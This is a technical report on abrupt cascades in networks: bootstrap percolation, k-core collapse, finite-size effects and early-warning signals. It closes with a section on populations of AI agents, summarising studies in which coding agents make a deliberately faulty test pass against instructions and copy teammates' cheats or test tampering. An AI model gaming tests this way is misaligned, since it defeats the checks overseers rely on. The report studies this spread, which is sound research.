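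*Finite size scaling for the core of large random hypergraphs* (Dembo and Montanari, 2008) had already proved a correction of this kind for pruning. In a hypergraph, a link can join three or more nodes. The pruning repeatedly removes any link containing a node that belongs to no other link, until either a core or nothing remains. When each link joins three nodes, a core appears if the total number of nodes is less than about 1.22 times the number of links.

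Their proof tracks the number of nodes that belong to exactly one link, since pruning stops when there are none left. Near the bottleneck, this number follows a parabola plus a random walk. The lowest point of the combined path is usually below its value at the centre of the parabola, so pruning stops and leaves a core more often than the value at the centre alone would imply. The uncertain range shrinks as n^(−1/2) and the correction as n^(−1/6), where n is the number of links. Ishikawa and Fontanari later found the same powers without a network.

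Dembo and Montanari also calculate the size of the correction. Applied to Ishikawa and Fontanari's population, their method raises the number of seeds needed for a 50% probability by about 0.85 × N^(1/3). For nine people this gives 2.8 seeds, close to the exact answer of three. The number rises from 28 to about 34 for 256 people, and from 1,111 to about 1,129 for 10,000. The shift grows as N^(1/3) and the uncertain range as N^(1/2), so their ratio shrinks as N^(−1/6). The chance of full activation at the critical seed fraction therefore rises with population size, from about 20% for 256 people to a third for 10,000 and 44% for 10 million.

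Engineers need this correction for some error-correcting codes. When part of a message is lost in transmission, a simple decoder recovers the missing bits one at a time and gets stuck exactly when the corresponding hypergraph has a core. Dembo and Montanari note that the limiting threshold is often a poor guide for blocks of 100 to 100,000 bits, the lengths used in practice. In their simulations of hypergraphs with 100 to 600 nodes, the corrected formula matched the results closely. Similar corrections probably apply to the k-core when k is at least 3, according to *Gibbs Measures and Phase Transitions on Sparse Random Graphs* (2009).

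As links are added to an Erdős–Rényi graph, the number present when the 3-core first appears has a standard deviation of about 0.87√n, according to Janson and Luczak, where n is now the number of nodes. In a graph with 1,000 nodes, the 3-core first appears after about 1,675 links, with a standard deviation of about 28. The chance that the graph has a 3-core rises from 10% to 90% as the mean degree increases from about 3.28 to 3.42. With a million nodes, the same rise occurs between about 3.349 and 3.353.

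The size of the core is also least predictable at the threshold, where it varies by on the order of n^(3/4) nodes instead of √n. For a million nodes, that is about 32,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Janson and Luczak attribute this to variation in when the core appears. A new core grows very fast, so it is noticeably larger in a graph where it appeared a few hundred links earlier.

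### The bootstrap percolation paradox

In the models above, the offset is smaller than the uncertain range in large populations, but on the square lattice with an activation threshold of 2, it is much larger than that range. Holroyd's limit for p log L is 0.548, where p is the seed density at which an L × L lattice tips, but *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) quotes an estimate of 0.245 ± 0.015 from simulations with L up to 28,800.

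For a lattice of that size, log L is 10.27. The threshold is 5.3% seeds when calculated from the proven limit and 2.4% when calculated from the simulated constant. On the lattice's 829 million sites, these percentages correspond to 44 million and 20 million seeds.

Other predictions from simulations also failed. Researchers first wrongly believed that an infinite lattice has a threshold above zero. Later they misjudged how the threshold depends on lattice size, then the constant, and then how fast the constant approaches its limit. Mathematicians call this the bootstrap percolation paradox. *Fredrickson–Andersen model in two dimensions* (2022) states, as an acknowledged simplification, that predictions based on simulations always fail, however advanced the theorems they take into account.

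Gravner and Holroyd (2007), in *Slow Convergence in Bootstrap Percolation*, explain why the simulations looked reliable. They proved that the threshold value of p log L is below its limit by at least a constant times 1/√(log L). Halving this bound requires raising L to the fourth power. The range of p log L over which the outcome is uncertain shrinks faster, almost as fast as 1/log L. Repeated simulations of a large lattice therefore agree closely, even though their results are still far from the limit.

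The offset exists because a patch of active sites can grow in many ways. The main calculation of the limit follows a patch that stays square. A real patch can meet two empty rows, grow sideways for a while, and continue upward once it is wide enough to reach a seed beyond them. Each detour is less likely than square growth, but the many possible detours together make a growing patch much more common. Their effect becomes negligible only when seeds are extremely rare, and the lattice then has to be enormous to contain a patch that keeps growing.

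The extrapolations remained inaccurate even after the exact limit was known. Gravner and Holroyd cite a fit to simulation data in which the gap shrinks as (log L)^(−0.2). *A sharper threshold for bootstrap percolation in two dimensions* (2010) then confirmed that the correct power is −0.5, apart from a factor that varies far more slowly.

### How theory and computation came to agree

Direct simulation becomes impractical at low seed densities because patches that can take over the lattice are rare. In *Bootstrap percolation is local*, Hartarsky and Teixeira (2024) avoid this problem by following a single patch that grows only by absorbing individual seeds. In the full model, separate patches can also grow and merge. Hartarsky and Teixeira proved that, for the usual rule with a threshold of 2, such mergers matter so little that the simpler model can replace the full one in the calculation.

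A single patch is always a rectangle. Its chances of growing further depend only on its width, its height and which of its sides are next to lines already known to be empty, so a computer can calculate the exact probability of reaching each size from the probabilities for smaller sizes. The amount of computation grows roughly as 1/p², compared with exponentially in 1/p for direct simulation. In 24 hours on one ordinary graphics card, Hartarsky and Teixeira reached a seed density of 0.00076%. Earlier large-scale simulations had not gone below about 1.6%.

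They ran the calculation for a closely related rule, in which a site activates when it is the last inactive corner of a small square. The constant for this rule tends to π²/6, or 1.645. Hartarsky and Teixeira (2024), in *Locality approach to the bootstrap percolation paradox*, list the resulting probabilities, which imply the following values:

| Seed density p | Lattice side at which one growing patch is expected | p log L |
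|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 240,000 | 0.77 |
| 1/32 | 2 × 10^13 | 0.95 |
| 1/128 | 10^69 | 1.24 |
| 1/1,024 | 10^660 | 1.48 |
| 1/131,072 | 10^92,700 | 1.63 |

On a lattice with 240,000 sites per side, the constant is less than half its limit. Even the last value is 1% too low. But Hartarsky and Teixeira recovered the limit to four digits, without using the theorem, by fitting a formula to the last four values. They also recovered the formula's next term to within 0.2%.

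In 2006, another group had used practically the same recursion for the stricter rule that requires an active neighbour in both the row and the column, but had predicted the wrong second term. According to Hartarsky and Teixeira, that group had limited its calculations to physically realistic sizes and assumed that the correction was a pure power of p. Over that range, a logarithm looks much like a small power. The stricter rule also depends more on patches merging, so the single-patch model is less accurate for it.

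For the usual rule, Hartarsky and Teixeira proved that in very large lattices

$$p\log L \approx 0.548-7.05\sqrt{p}.$$

By this formula, the constant comes within 10% of its limit only when the lattice is about 10^3,500 sites wide. At a seed density of 2.4%, the correction is 1.09, which would make p log L negative. Adding the next proven term to a limit formula can therefore make it less accurate at ordinary lattice sizes.

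### Errors in both directions

A threshold measured in a small population can be wrong for a large one, and a threshold calculated for an infinite population can be wrong for a small one. Both errors appear in Ishikawa and Fontanari's model. With the correction included, the chance of full activation is roughly:

| Seeds | 256 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | below 0.1% |
| 12% | 30% | 96% |
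| 14% | 60% | nearly 100% |

Even if most test groups of 256 people fail to tip with 12% seeds, 12% may not be safe for 10,000 people. In the smaller groups, 10% is not safe even though it is below the theoretical threshold of 11.1%, because about one group in ten tips.

On the lattice, the errors are larger and the threshold depends on the lattice's size. Within the simulated range, a constant of 0.245 gives a threshold of about 3.5% for a lattice 1,000 sites wide and 2.4% for one 28,800 sites wide. A seed density of 3% would leave most of the smaller lattice inactive but activate all of the larger one. Someone using the limit formula would expect even 4% to leave the larger lattice mostly inactive.

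Runs at several population sizes can show whether the threshold shifts with size, but each size needs enough independent runs. If one population in ten tips at a given setting, there is about a 35% chance that none will tip in ten runs.

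## What can be measured before a collapse

Someone watching a network may want to know how close it is to the threshold, whether a current cascade will stop by itself, or when the next trigger will come. The distance to the threshold depends on the state of the whole network, and an observer can estimate it before a cascade starts. To judge whether a current cascade will stop, the observer has to distinguish a plateau before collapse from a disturbance that is dying out. The next trigger is harder to predict because it may be a chance event or somebody's decision, in which case the network may contain no information about it.

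### Why the active fraction is a poor gauge

The share of active nodes is the easiest thing to count, but the share at which a network tips differs from one network to another. The network with mean degree 5 and an activation threshold of 3 tips when 26% of its nodes are active. The network with four neighbours per node and a threshold of 2 tips at 34%, and the million-node network with mean degree 20 tips at about 0.26%.

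The share of agents that are active can also stay high until just before a collapse. *Structural stability of interaction networks against negative external fields* (Yoon, Goltsev and Mendes, 2018) simulates Erdős–Rényi networks of 10,000 agents with mean degree 10. Outside pressure determined how many active neighbours an agent needed to stay active. As this number rose from three to six, the active share fell only from 99.7% to 92%. At seven it was 75%, and at eight no agent remained active.

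The response to a small change is more informative. Differentiating the equation for the active fraction Z with respect to the seed fraction f gives

$$\frac{dZ}{df}=\frac{P(\text{Poisson}(cZ)\le r-1)}{1-b},$$

where b is the branching factor. For the network with mean degree 5 and a threshold of 3:

| Seeds | Active at the end | Branching factor | Active nodes gained per extra seed |
|---|---|---|---|
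| 10% | 12% | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 13% | 20% | 0.80 | 4.5 |
| 13.6% | 24% | 0.94 | 15 |

Between the first and last rows, the active share doubles while the response grows more than eightfold. Most of the warning signals physicists have proposed are ways to measure this response without adding seeds.

### Random observers

Goltsev and Dorogovtsev propose measuring the response with "observers", which are ordinary nodes chosen at random to report on their surroundings. For a k-core, the method has five steps:

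1. Choose a random fraction h of all nodes as observers.
2. Prune the network to its k-core, which may remove some of the observers.
3. Keep the observers that are marginal, with exactly k neighbours in the core.
4. From each of these, follow links through other marginal nodes and record every marginal node reached.
5. Divide the number of distinct nodes recorded by the number of nodes in the core. Call the result S.

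The susceptibility χ is the rate at which S grows as the share of observers increases. To estimate it, one adds a few observers, measures the change in S, and averages over many random choices.

An observer in a marginal cluster finds the whole cluster. A cluster of s nodes contains at least one observer with probability 1 − (1 − h)^s. If the core has M nodes and N_s marginal clusters of size s, then

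$$S=\frac{1}{M}\sum_s sN_s\left[1-(1-h)^s\right],\qquad \chi=\frac{dS}{dh}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_s s^2N_s(1-h)^{s-1}.$$

Because of the factor s², large clusters dominate χ. Near the threshold, cluster sizes follow the 3/2 power law up to a cutoff s*, and the sum becomes

$$\chi\propto\frac{1}{\sqrt{h+1/s^*}}.$$

Since 1/s* is proportional to the distance from the threshold, χ grows as one over the square root of that distance when observers are few. χ therefore doubles only after three-quarters of the remaining distance has gone. Ordinary percolation gives a stronger warning, because its susceptibility grows as one over the distance and doubles when the distance halves.

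The share of observers limits how high the signal can go. Once a cluster has more than about 1/h nodes, it probably contains an observer already, and another one there finds nothing new. At the threshold, χ is therefore proportional to 1/√h. We can calculate the full curve for the 3-core of an Erdős–Rényi graph from its branching factor:

| Mean degree minus threshold | χ with very few observers | χ with 0.1% observers | χ with 1% observers |
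|---|---|---|---|
| 0.649 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 11 | 5.8 |
| 0.001 | 40 | 22 | 6.6 |
| 0 | no limit | 26 | 6.5 |

When 1% of nodes are observers, the signal hardly changes over the last 0.01 before the threshold. Using fewer observers raises the limit but makes the measurement noisier. In a network of 10,000 nodes, 0.1% is ten observers, and near the threshold only about two of them would be marginal members of the core. The method suits large networks, or networks where a monitor can repeat the measurement with many sets of observers.

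The signal also appears only when the threshold is approached from above. Below it there is no core, so χ is zero even when a core is about to reappear.

Goltsev and Dorogovtsev derived the k-core result from the known law for cluster sizes and did not simulate it. Their plots show solutions of the equations for another model, in which every node has three neighbours and some also depend on a partner elsewhere in the network. They did not apply the method to data from a real system.

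An observer in a k-core still needs a good deal of information to use this method, even though it is presented as a way to avoid mapping every cluster. Once pruning has finished, each remaining node can count its neighbours, and it is marginal if the count equals k. The observer must know k and be able to get these counts from its neighbours, which must be able to get them from their own neighbours.

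### Marginal clusters in simulations

The earlier proposal by Yoon and colleagues uses the same clusters but requires mapping all of them. At each level of damage or pressure, they prune the network, find every marginal cluster, and calculate the average size of the cluster containing a random marginal node. A rising average means the core is approaching collapse.

They tested this on Erdős–Rényi networks of 100,000 nodes with mean degree 10, averaging over 500 runs. As random damage increased, the average cluster size for the 3-core rose to a sharp peak where the core collapsed. It also had a smaller peak at lighter damage, where the 4-core collapsed. By the threshold formula, the 4-core disappears when 49% of the nodes have been removed and the 3-core when 66% have, so the signal rose and fell once while the 3-core was still far from collapse.

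Yoon and colleagues attribute the smaller peak to links between the marginal nodes of the two cores, but the tree equations do not predict this peak. At 49% damage, the equations give an average marginal cluster of only 1.3 nodes in the 3-core, and this average grows smoothly on both sides of that point. Both theory and simulation support the main peak, but the smaller one still needs an explanation.

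Uneven link strengths change what a peak indicates. When Yoon and colleagues gave the links moderately varied strengths, the signal for the innermost core peaked at a pressure slightly below the one that destroyed the whole network. With heavy-tailed strengths, the innermost core disappeared long before the giant component did, and further peaks followed as successive cores collapsed, so each peak marked one stage of a gradual breakdown.

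### Slow recovery

Near a tipping point, a system takes longer to return to normal after a small disturbance. If new disturbances keep arriving, their effects overlap, so the system's state varies more and resembles its recent past more closely. *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks* (MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda, 2023) cites studies that used these signs to predict failures in electrical grids and to reverse blooms of cyanobacteria.

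If each disturbance shrinks to a fraction b of its size at each step, where b is the branching factor, then the correlation between successive measurements is b and the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − b²). Raising b from 0.80 to 0.94 roughly triples the variance.

Flips in bootstrap percolation and pruning are permanent, so an observer must instead measure how long each small cascade takes to stop. This time also grows as one over the square root of the distance, so it doubles when the distance falls to a quarter. Yoon and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the growth of marginal clusters, so if both signals rise together, they are largely the same piece of evidence.

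An observer can measure how a network responds to disturbances without knowing its members' individual thresholds or links. But this takes many disturbances, because most cascades are small and a few are very large. If random members of a 3-core are removed one at a time when the mean degree is 0.01 above the collapse threshold, each removal brings down 24 others on average, with a standard deviation of about 53. Estimating that average to within 10% takes about 460 removals, which in a million-node network would use up half of the core's remaining margin. Observing natural disturbances instead does no additional damage, but the observer must be able to tell where each one began.

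Two studies suggest that monitoring a few nodes can be enough to detect slowing, though neither used a threshold cascade. MacLaren and colleagues simulated nodes that each had a low and a high state. Sets of five nodes often gave at least as good a warning as the whole network. When nodes were moving from low to high, it was useful to monitor the low nodes that received the most input from their neighbours. These nodes are the closest equivalent to marginal nodes. The best set depended on the direction of the change and on which nodes had already switched.

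In *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, Kato and Masuda (2026) studied oscillators that synchronize as the coupling between them grows. In networks of 43 to 217 nodes, observing three to five well-chosen nodes worked nearly as well as observing all of them, on two measures. However, choosing those nodes first required observing every node at one coupling strength, so the method reduces only the monitoring that follows.

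### Recognising a cascade during its plateau

Once a cascade has started, the obvious measurement is the number of nodes that flip in each round. In the equations for the 3-core, however, the start of a plateau closely resembles a cascade that is about to stop. For example, suppose two networks have a million nodes each, one with a mean degree 0.01 below the threshold and the other 0.01 above it. In round 10, the first loses about 8,300 nodes and the second about 7,300. The first does not lose twice as many as the second until around round 27. It collapses near round 90, so there is still time to act, but an observer normally has only one network and cannot make this comparison.

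The ratio of successive rounds needs no comparison, since a ratio that stays above 1 means the cascade is growing. Its precision depends on how many nodes fall in each round. Around the middle of the plateau, the number of other nodes that each falling node brings down has a standard deviation of 0.71. In a network of 10,000 nodes with a mean degree 0.1 below the threshold, about 140 nodes fall in the slowest round. The ratio then has a random error of about 0.06, as large as its rise from 0.99 in round 13 to 1.05 in round 16. With 1,000 nodes, the error is about 0.19.

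An observer who can count each node's remaining neighbours can estimate the branching factor more precisely than by counting flips. In the 3-core, the branching factor during the plateau is twice the share of remaining links that lead to marginal nodes. In the 10,000-node example, this estimate uses about 4,000 links instead of 140 flips. It also helps identify the point at which collapse becomes nearly certain.

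Neither measurement reliably predicts when the collapse will happen. Zhang and colleagues found that when links were as long as the network was wide, the standard deviation of a cascade's duration at the threshold grew with network size at the same rate as its mean. Plateaus therefore last longer in larger networks, but their length is no more predictable relative to the mean.

### Friendster

Friendster, one of the first large social networking sites, lost most of its users after 2009 and closed in its original form in 2011. Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2013), in *Social Resilience in Online Communities*, analysed an archived copy with 117 million users and 2.58 billion links. They assumed that people leave once the benefit from their remaining friends no longer justifies the effort of staying. If everyone needs at least K friends to stay, the users who remain form the K-core.

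To reproduce the collapse, Garcia and colleagues raised K by 6 each month, from 3 at the start of the decline to 67 in June 2010. They compared the size of the resulting core with the number of Google searches for the site, which they used as a stand-in for active users. The two matched closely, with an R² of 0.972.

This support is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had no measurements of the costs and benefits that determine K, and they chose its first and last values to match estimates of the number of users at those times. A steady decline between two fixed points leaves limited room for a poor fit. The result also does not show an abrupt transition, because the core shrank gradually as K rose, at a pace set by the assumed increase in K.

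Garcia and colleagues also describe a possible warning sign. They ordered users by account number and calculated the share of each group of newcomers that belonged only to the outer cores, below the 6-core. The share was about 30% soon after the site opened, peaked after the site had 22 million users, and passed 50% before the site reached 80 million. But the archive did not record when links formed, so these figures come from the final network, and nobody could have calculated them while the site was growing. Later users also had less time to make friends, which would lower their position in the cores even on a healthy site.

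In a comparison with four other sites, Facebook and LiveJournal, which were successful at the time, were less resilient than Friendster, Orkut and Myspace, which had failed or were declining. A simple warning score would need the opposite result. The two successful sites would have lost 80% of their users at a K of about 10, while the other three would have withstood values above 60. Some of the datasets were small or biased samples, but the Friendster and LiveJournal data were nearly complete. A site with a deep core can still collapse if K rises far enough, and Garcia and colleagues conclude that network structure alone cannot explain which sites failed.

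*The mechanism of collapse of the Friendster network* re-examines how the network changed over time and finds that the collapse began at the centre of the core structure. This disputes the account in which a steadily rising K removes the outer layers first. Which users to monitor depends on which account is right. In simulations by Yoon and colleagues, pressure on everyone removed the outer cores first, while random losses destroyed the innermost core first.

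### Plants and pollinators

Ecologists call a relationship mutualistic when both species benefit, as plants and their pollinators do. Morone, Del Ferraro and Makse (2018), in *The k-core as a predictor of structural collapse in mutualistic ecosystems*, started from standard equations for how such species grow, compete and die. The benefit from partners levels off as partners become more abundant. They replaced this gradual response with an on/off switch, so that a species helps its partners only if it receives enough help itself. The amount it needs is

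$$K=\frac{\alpha s(\gamma+d)}{(\gamma-d)^2},$$

where γ is the strength of the interactions, d the death rate, s the strength of competition within a species, and α the level at which benefits start to level off. As interactions weaken, K rises. The species that still help others form a k-core, and the ecosystem collapses when K exceeds the number of its innermost core.

Morone and colleagues tested the switch by simulating the original equations on a network of 87 plants and 99 pollinators from the Chilean Andes. Its innermost core is the 4-core, so the network is predicted to collapse at K = 4. For death rates between 0.1 and 0.3, the range they take from earlier work, the simulated network collapsed at K between 3.7 and 4.5. The error exceeded 20% only when death rates were above 1 and interaction strengths varied widely.

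The simplified theory also predicts a series of smaller drops as K passes 1, 2 and 3 and the outer layers stop contributing. The original equations gave a smooth decline followed by one collapse, so an ecologist waiting for the smaller drops as a warning might never see them.

Morone and colleagues tested the theory on field data from nine ecosystems in which researchers had recorded how often animals visited plants. All nine had a K below the number of their innermost core, as the theory requires of ecosystems that still exist. But none of them had collapsed, so the test cannot show that the boundary is in the right place, because a theory that put it much further away would also have passed.

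The innermost core gives the location of the threshold, but an ecologist must also measure γ, d, s and α to find the distance to it. The core may stay the same while interactions weaken, so tracking it alone could show no change before the collapse. Morone and colleagues found that in some networks other measures, such as the average number of partners, can also predict the tipping point well.

### Where the signals fail

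In a spatial network, an average over all nodes can miss the one patch that triggers a collapse. Zhang and colleagues write that the boundaries between their stable, metastable and activatable regimes "lack reliable early-warning indicators". They infer this from how abruptly the critical patch size changes at the boundaries, and do not report testing any candidate indicators. In the lattice model of Xue and colleagues, the average branching factor also failed to identify the threshold when links were short.

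A patch with a radius of 20 has about 1,260 nodes, or 0.13% of a million-node network, so it has little effect on the average. If 1% of all nodes are observers, about 13 of the 10,000 are inside the patch. Local averages would be more sensitive. Dividing the network into blocks of 40 × 40 nodes gives 625 blocks with 16 observers each. But if every block has a 1% chance of a false alarm, each survey will produce about six false alarms.

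The signals also fail to warn of deliberate triggers, because χ and the branching factor both describe responses to random disturbances. In the network where every node has five neighbours and needs three active ones, seeding a random 16.7% of the nodes gives a branching factor of only 0.28, which suggests the network is far from tipping. According to the cavity calculation described earlier, the same number of well-chosen seeds would activate the whole network.

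Conditions can also change too fast for anyone to measure the response. Suppose the mean degree of a network falls by 0.01 per round. When it is 0.06 above the 3-core threshold, the network will reach the threshold in six rounds, and a disturbance also takes about six rounds to fade. If the network is any closer, it will cross the threshold before an observer has seen one recovery. If the mean degree falls by only 0.0001 per round, an observer can still see a full recovery until the network is about 0.003 above the threshold, where the signal is already several times stronger.

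Ehstand, Donner and colleagues (2023), in *Network percolation provides early warnings of abrupt changes in coupled oscillatory systems*, distinguish tipping caused by gradual change from tipping caused by noise or by change that is too fast. They say it is an open question whether the last two have general warning signs. In their model, 500 coupled oscillators switched state at irregular times without gradually approaching a critical point. They linked oscillators whose recent fluctuations were strongly correlated, and a giant component formed in the resulting network before the switches. These switches were recurring stages of a cycle, so a build-up preceded each one, whereas a single outside shock may have no build-up.

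An observer who doesn't know how many neighbours each node needs can misjudge how close a network is to collapse, and more data on activity may not reveal the error. A random network with mean degree 5.2 is 1.85 above the threshold for a 3-core but only 0.05 above the threshold for a 4-core. If the observer believes that nodes need three neighbours when they need four, the network will appear safe when it is close to collapse. Missing links cause the opposite error. A random network with mean degree 3.6 has a 3-core, but an observer who sees a random 90% of its links would calculate that it has none.

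### False alarms

A signal that rises before every known collapse may also rise when no collapse follows. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 networks are approaching a threshold, and that a signal detects nine of them but also gives a false alarm for 5% of the other 990. It produces about 59 alarms, of which about 50 are false. A study of only the ten networks approaching the threshold would find a 90% detection rate but could not measure the false alarms.

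Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, found a further bias in tests based on historical collapses. They applied common warning statistics to simulated systems that had tipped purely by chance, without approaching a threshold, and found more false positives than usual. This is probably because a system tips by chance after an unusual run of disturbances in one direction, which resembles slow recovery. A researcher who collects past collapses and finds warning signs before them may therefore be looking at chance events. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that purely random transitions may never be detectable in advance.

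The network studies do not show how common false alarms are. MacLaren and colleagues scored signals by how steadily they rose as a transition approached, as did Kato and Masuda. This score measures whether a signal appears before a transition. Measuring false alarms requires networks that change by a similar amount without tipping.

For example, the network with evenly spread thresholds described earlier has a branching factor of about 0.9 while seeds are rare, so someone monitoring it could easily conclude that a collapse was near, although its active fraction never jumps. In a network that is approaching a jump, the branching factor keeps rising toward 1. Detecting this trend requires a series of readings taken as conditions change.

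### Who can anticipate which collapse

Collapse is most predictable when it is a hybrid transition in a large network with long-range links, conditions change slowly, and disturbances are random. An observer who knows the thresholds and can count neighbours can directly estimate how close the network is to collapse. An observer who sees only total activity can still track how the network responds to known disturbances, but needs many disturbances to do so. Neither observer can predict which disturbance will start the final cascade.

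Collapse by nucleation is hard to anticipate from averages. Local data make it easier to anticipate but produce more false alarms, and the first critical patch may still form by chance.

If the trigger is deliberate, the monitor needs to know as much about the links as the attacker does, which random observers cannot provide. A monitor with a complete map can run the same fast algorithms that an attacker would use to find small contagious sets. The smallest set found shows how many seeds would be enough for an attack, but not whether anyone intends one. A better algorithm might find a smaller set.

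## Do populations of AI agents meet the conditions for abrupt flips?

An AI agent is a language model that reads instructions, messages and files and then acts, for example by writing code or sharing a post. Agents that read one another's work form a network, in which one agent's behaviour can change another's. The earlier sections' equations apply to such a network if agents need several active neighbours before they flip, stay flipped, have few links that last, and keep the same thresholds. Researchers can check these conditions more easily for AI agents than for people, because they can put copies of one agent in the same situation hundreds of times. The results depend on the behaviour. One example is often enough to make a coding agent cheat, but agents deciding whether to share a post or accept a claim often wait for several, and experiments on such decisions have produced abrupt flips.

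### One example is often enough for cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Those that made the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated.

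Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic label marked code that passed the tests as accepted. One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents for each combination of model and number:

| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
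| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat in the record raises the rate by 41 to 77 percentage points, and two more add only 4 to 10. A response of this shape rules out the bootstrap jump in a tree-like network. If each additional active neighbour adds less to the probability of flipping than the one before, the right side of the equation for Z, plotted against Z, bends downward everywhere. It starts above the diagonal and crosses it once, so there is only one solution at any seed fraction, and no pair that could merge and vanish to produce a jump. The extreme case is a threshold of 1, where one active neighbour is enough for a flip and further ones add nothing.

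Cheating can spread easily even without a jump. Suppose agents that respond like gpt-5.6-terra each have six contacts in a random network, and none of them cheats unprompted. An agent that starts to cheat has five contacts besides the one it copied, and about 41% of them copy it. The branching factor is therefore about 2, and cheating that starts with one agent and does not die out early would reach nearly half of the network.

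Vaid also directly tested 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent had six neighbours. Each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Agents saw their neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

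Vaid reports only whether an agent had any cheating neighbours, so we can't tell from these figures how agents respond to one, two or three. The figures could result from a threshold of 1 that triggers cheating 44% of the time, or from a mixture of higher thresholds. More direct evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which 61 of 80 agents cheated when one of six teammates' submissions was an unlabelled cheat.

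The network figures also include cheating that was not contagious. In each network, 191 agents were free to choose, and at most six of them (3%) were neighbours of the planted cheater. At least 8 of the 11 percentage points in the first round therefore came from agents with no cheating neighbour. Vaid found a possible reason. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, while none did when the record was empty. In the networks that worked on a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule despite the planted cheater. If the comparison of 44% with 2% pools both problems, part of the gap comes from differences between the problems. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of contagion.

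In a network with five onward contacts per agent, a behaviour that spreads through single exposures dies out if fewer than 20% of exposed agents copy it. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 76% of agents cheated without a warning, 15% after one warning from an honest agent, and 2.5% after two. Warnings that reach every agent could therefore stop this kind of spread. But when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

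Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found more variation between models. They trained small models to tamper with the test software, then gave their code to other agents as reference material. With three, five and ten reference submissions from one such model, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the tampering in 52%, 74% and 85% of its own submissions, and Qwen3-235B in 9%, 25% and 41%. If each reference had an independent chance of leading the agent to tamper, the rate at three references would imply 70% at five and 91% at ten for Claude Opus 4.7, close to the measured rates. For Qwen3-235B, the same calculation gives only 15% and 28%, so this model seems to respond to reinforcement as well.

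Hu and colleagues also estimate a propagation factor, which plays the same role as the branching factor when agents work one after another. Suppose each agent reads k passing submissions from earlier agents, and a small share x of these are hacks. The agent sees exactly one hack with a probability of about kx. If it then copies the hack with probability θ₁, and honest attempts pass with probability u₀, the share of hacks among the next passing submissions is about

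$$\frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}\,x.$$

Hacks therefore multiply more easily on hard tasks, where few honest attempts pass. In the experiments, hacking persisted along several chains of agents on hard tasks after the original source had left, but on the full set of tasks honest solutions diluted it.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) treats the spread of false claims between agents as an epidemic in which agents can reject a claim or correct it later. This is a more natural starting point than bootstrap percolation for behaviour that spreads after a single exposure.

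### Sharing a post or accepting a claim can take several neighbours

*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) tested agents that held a yes-or-no opinion and were told what share of their peers disagreed. The probability that an agent changed its opinion followed an S-shaped curve, staying low under weak pressure and then rising steeply. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while ChatGPT-4o-mini changed even when only a minority did. On such a curve, each additional disagreeing neighbour at first raises the probability of changing by more than the one before, so the equation for Z can have several solutions and a jump is possible.

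In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) found the same shape when agents decided whether to believe a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. When they then simulated networks of 30 agents, acceptance fell sharply from near-full to low as the forecasts became less plausible. Close to the transition, the same forecast became widely accepted in some runs but not in others.

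Forecasts also spread further on clustered networks than on random ones with the same number of links, reaching an average of 67% of agents compared with 43%. This suggests that reinforcement helps them spread, because an agent in a cluster is more likely to hear the same claim from several neighbours. In Vaid's experiment, cheating was less common in clustered networks (26%) than in random ones (34%), although the experiment had little power to detect a difference. Thirty agents are too few to tell whether the sharp change would still be a jump in a large population.

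The closest match to the theory in this report is in Baumann and Starnini (2026), *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. Their agents ran on a small open model, mistral:7b, and decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. An agent that declined decided again whenever another contact shared the post, and sharing was permanent. For each post, they measured the probability g(m, d) that an agent with d contacts shares the post in a single decision when m of them have shared it. An agent that has seen its count rise from 1 to m has had m chances, so it has shared with probability

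$$F(m,d)=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl[1-g(j,d)\bigr].$$

With a 20% chance at each of three exposures, for example, F is 49%. This is equivalent to giving each agent a random threshold, as in Miller's mapping of the epidemic process. In the notation of the earlier sections, their equation for the cascade is

$$Z=f+(1-f)\sum_d\frac{d\,w_d}{c}\,\bigl\langle F(m,d)\bigr\rangle,$$

where the brackets average over the number m of active neighbours among the other d − 1. If F is 0 below r and 1 from r upward, this is exactly the equation for bootstrap percolation.

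The equation predicted the outcome of simulations in which 1,000 agents each queried the language model. On Erdős–Rényi networks with mean degree 5, the fraction of agents who shared the post jumped for all four posts, at seed fractions between 6% and 21%. At mean degree 2, it rose smoothly for three posts. For the fourth, which defended gun ownership, it jumped to 73% at a seed fraction of 1.6%. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared this post, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts.

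Agents with more contacts had higher thresholds, but these were a smaller fraction of their contacts. Agents became more likely than not to share in a single decision when about 6 or 7 of 20 contacts had shared, 9 to 15 of 50, or 12 to 18 of 152. Using one average curve for all agents, regardless of how many contacts they had, gave large errors on networks with hubs.

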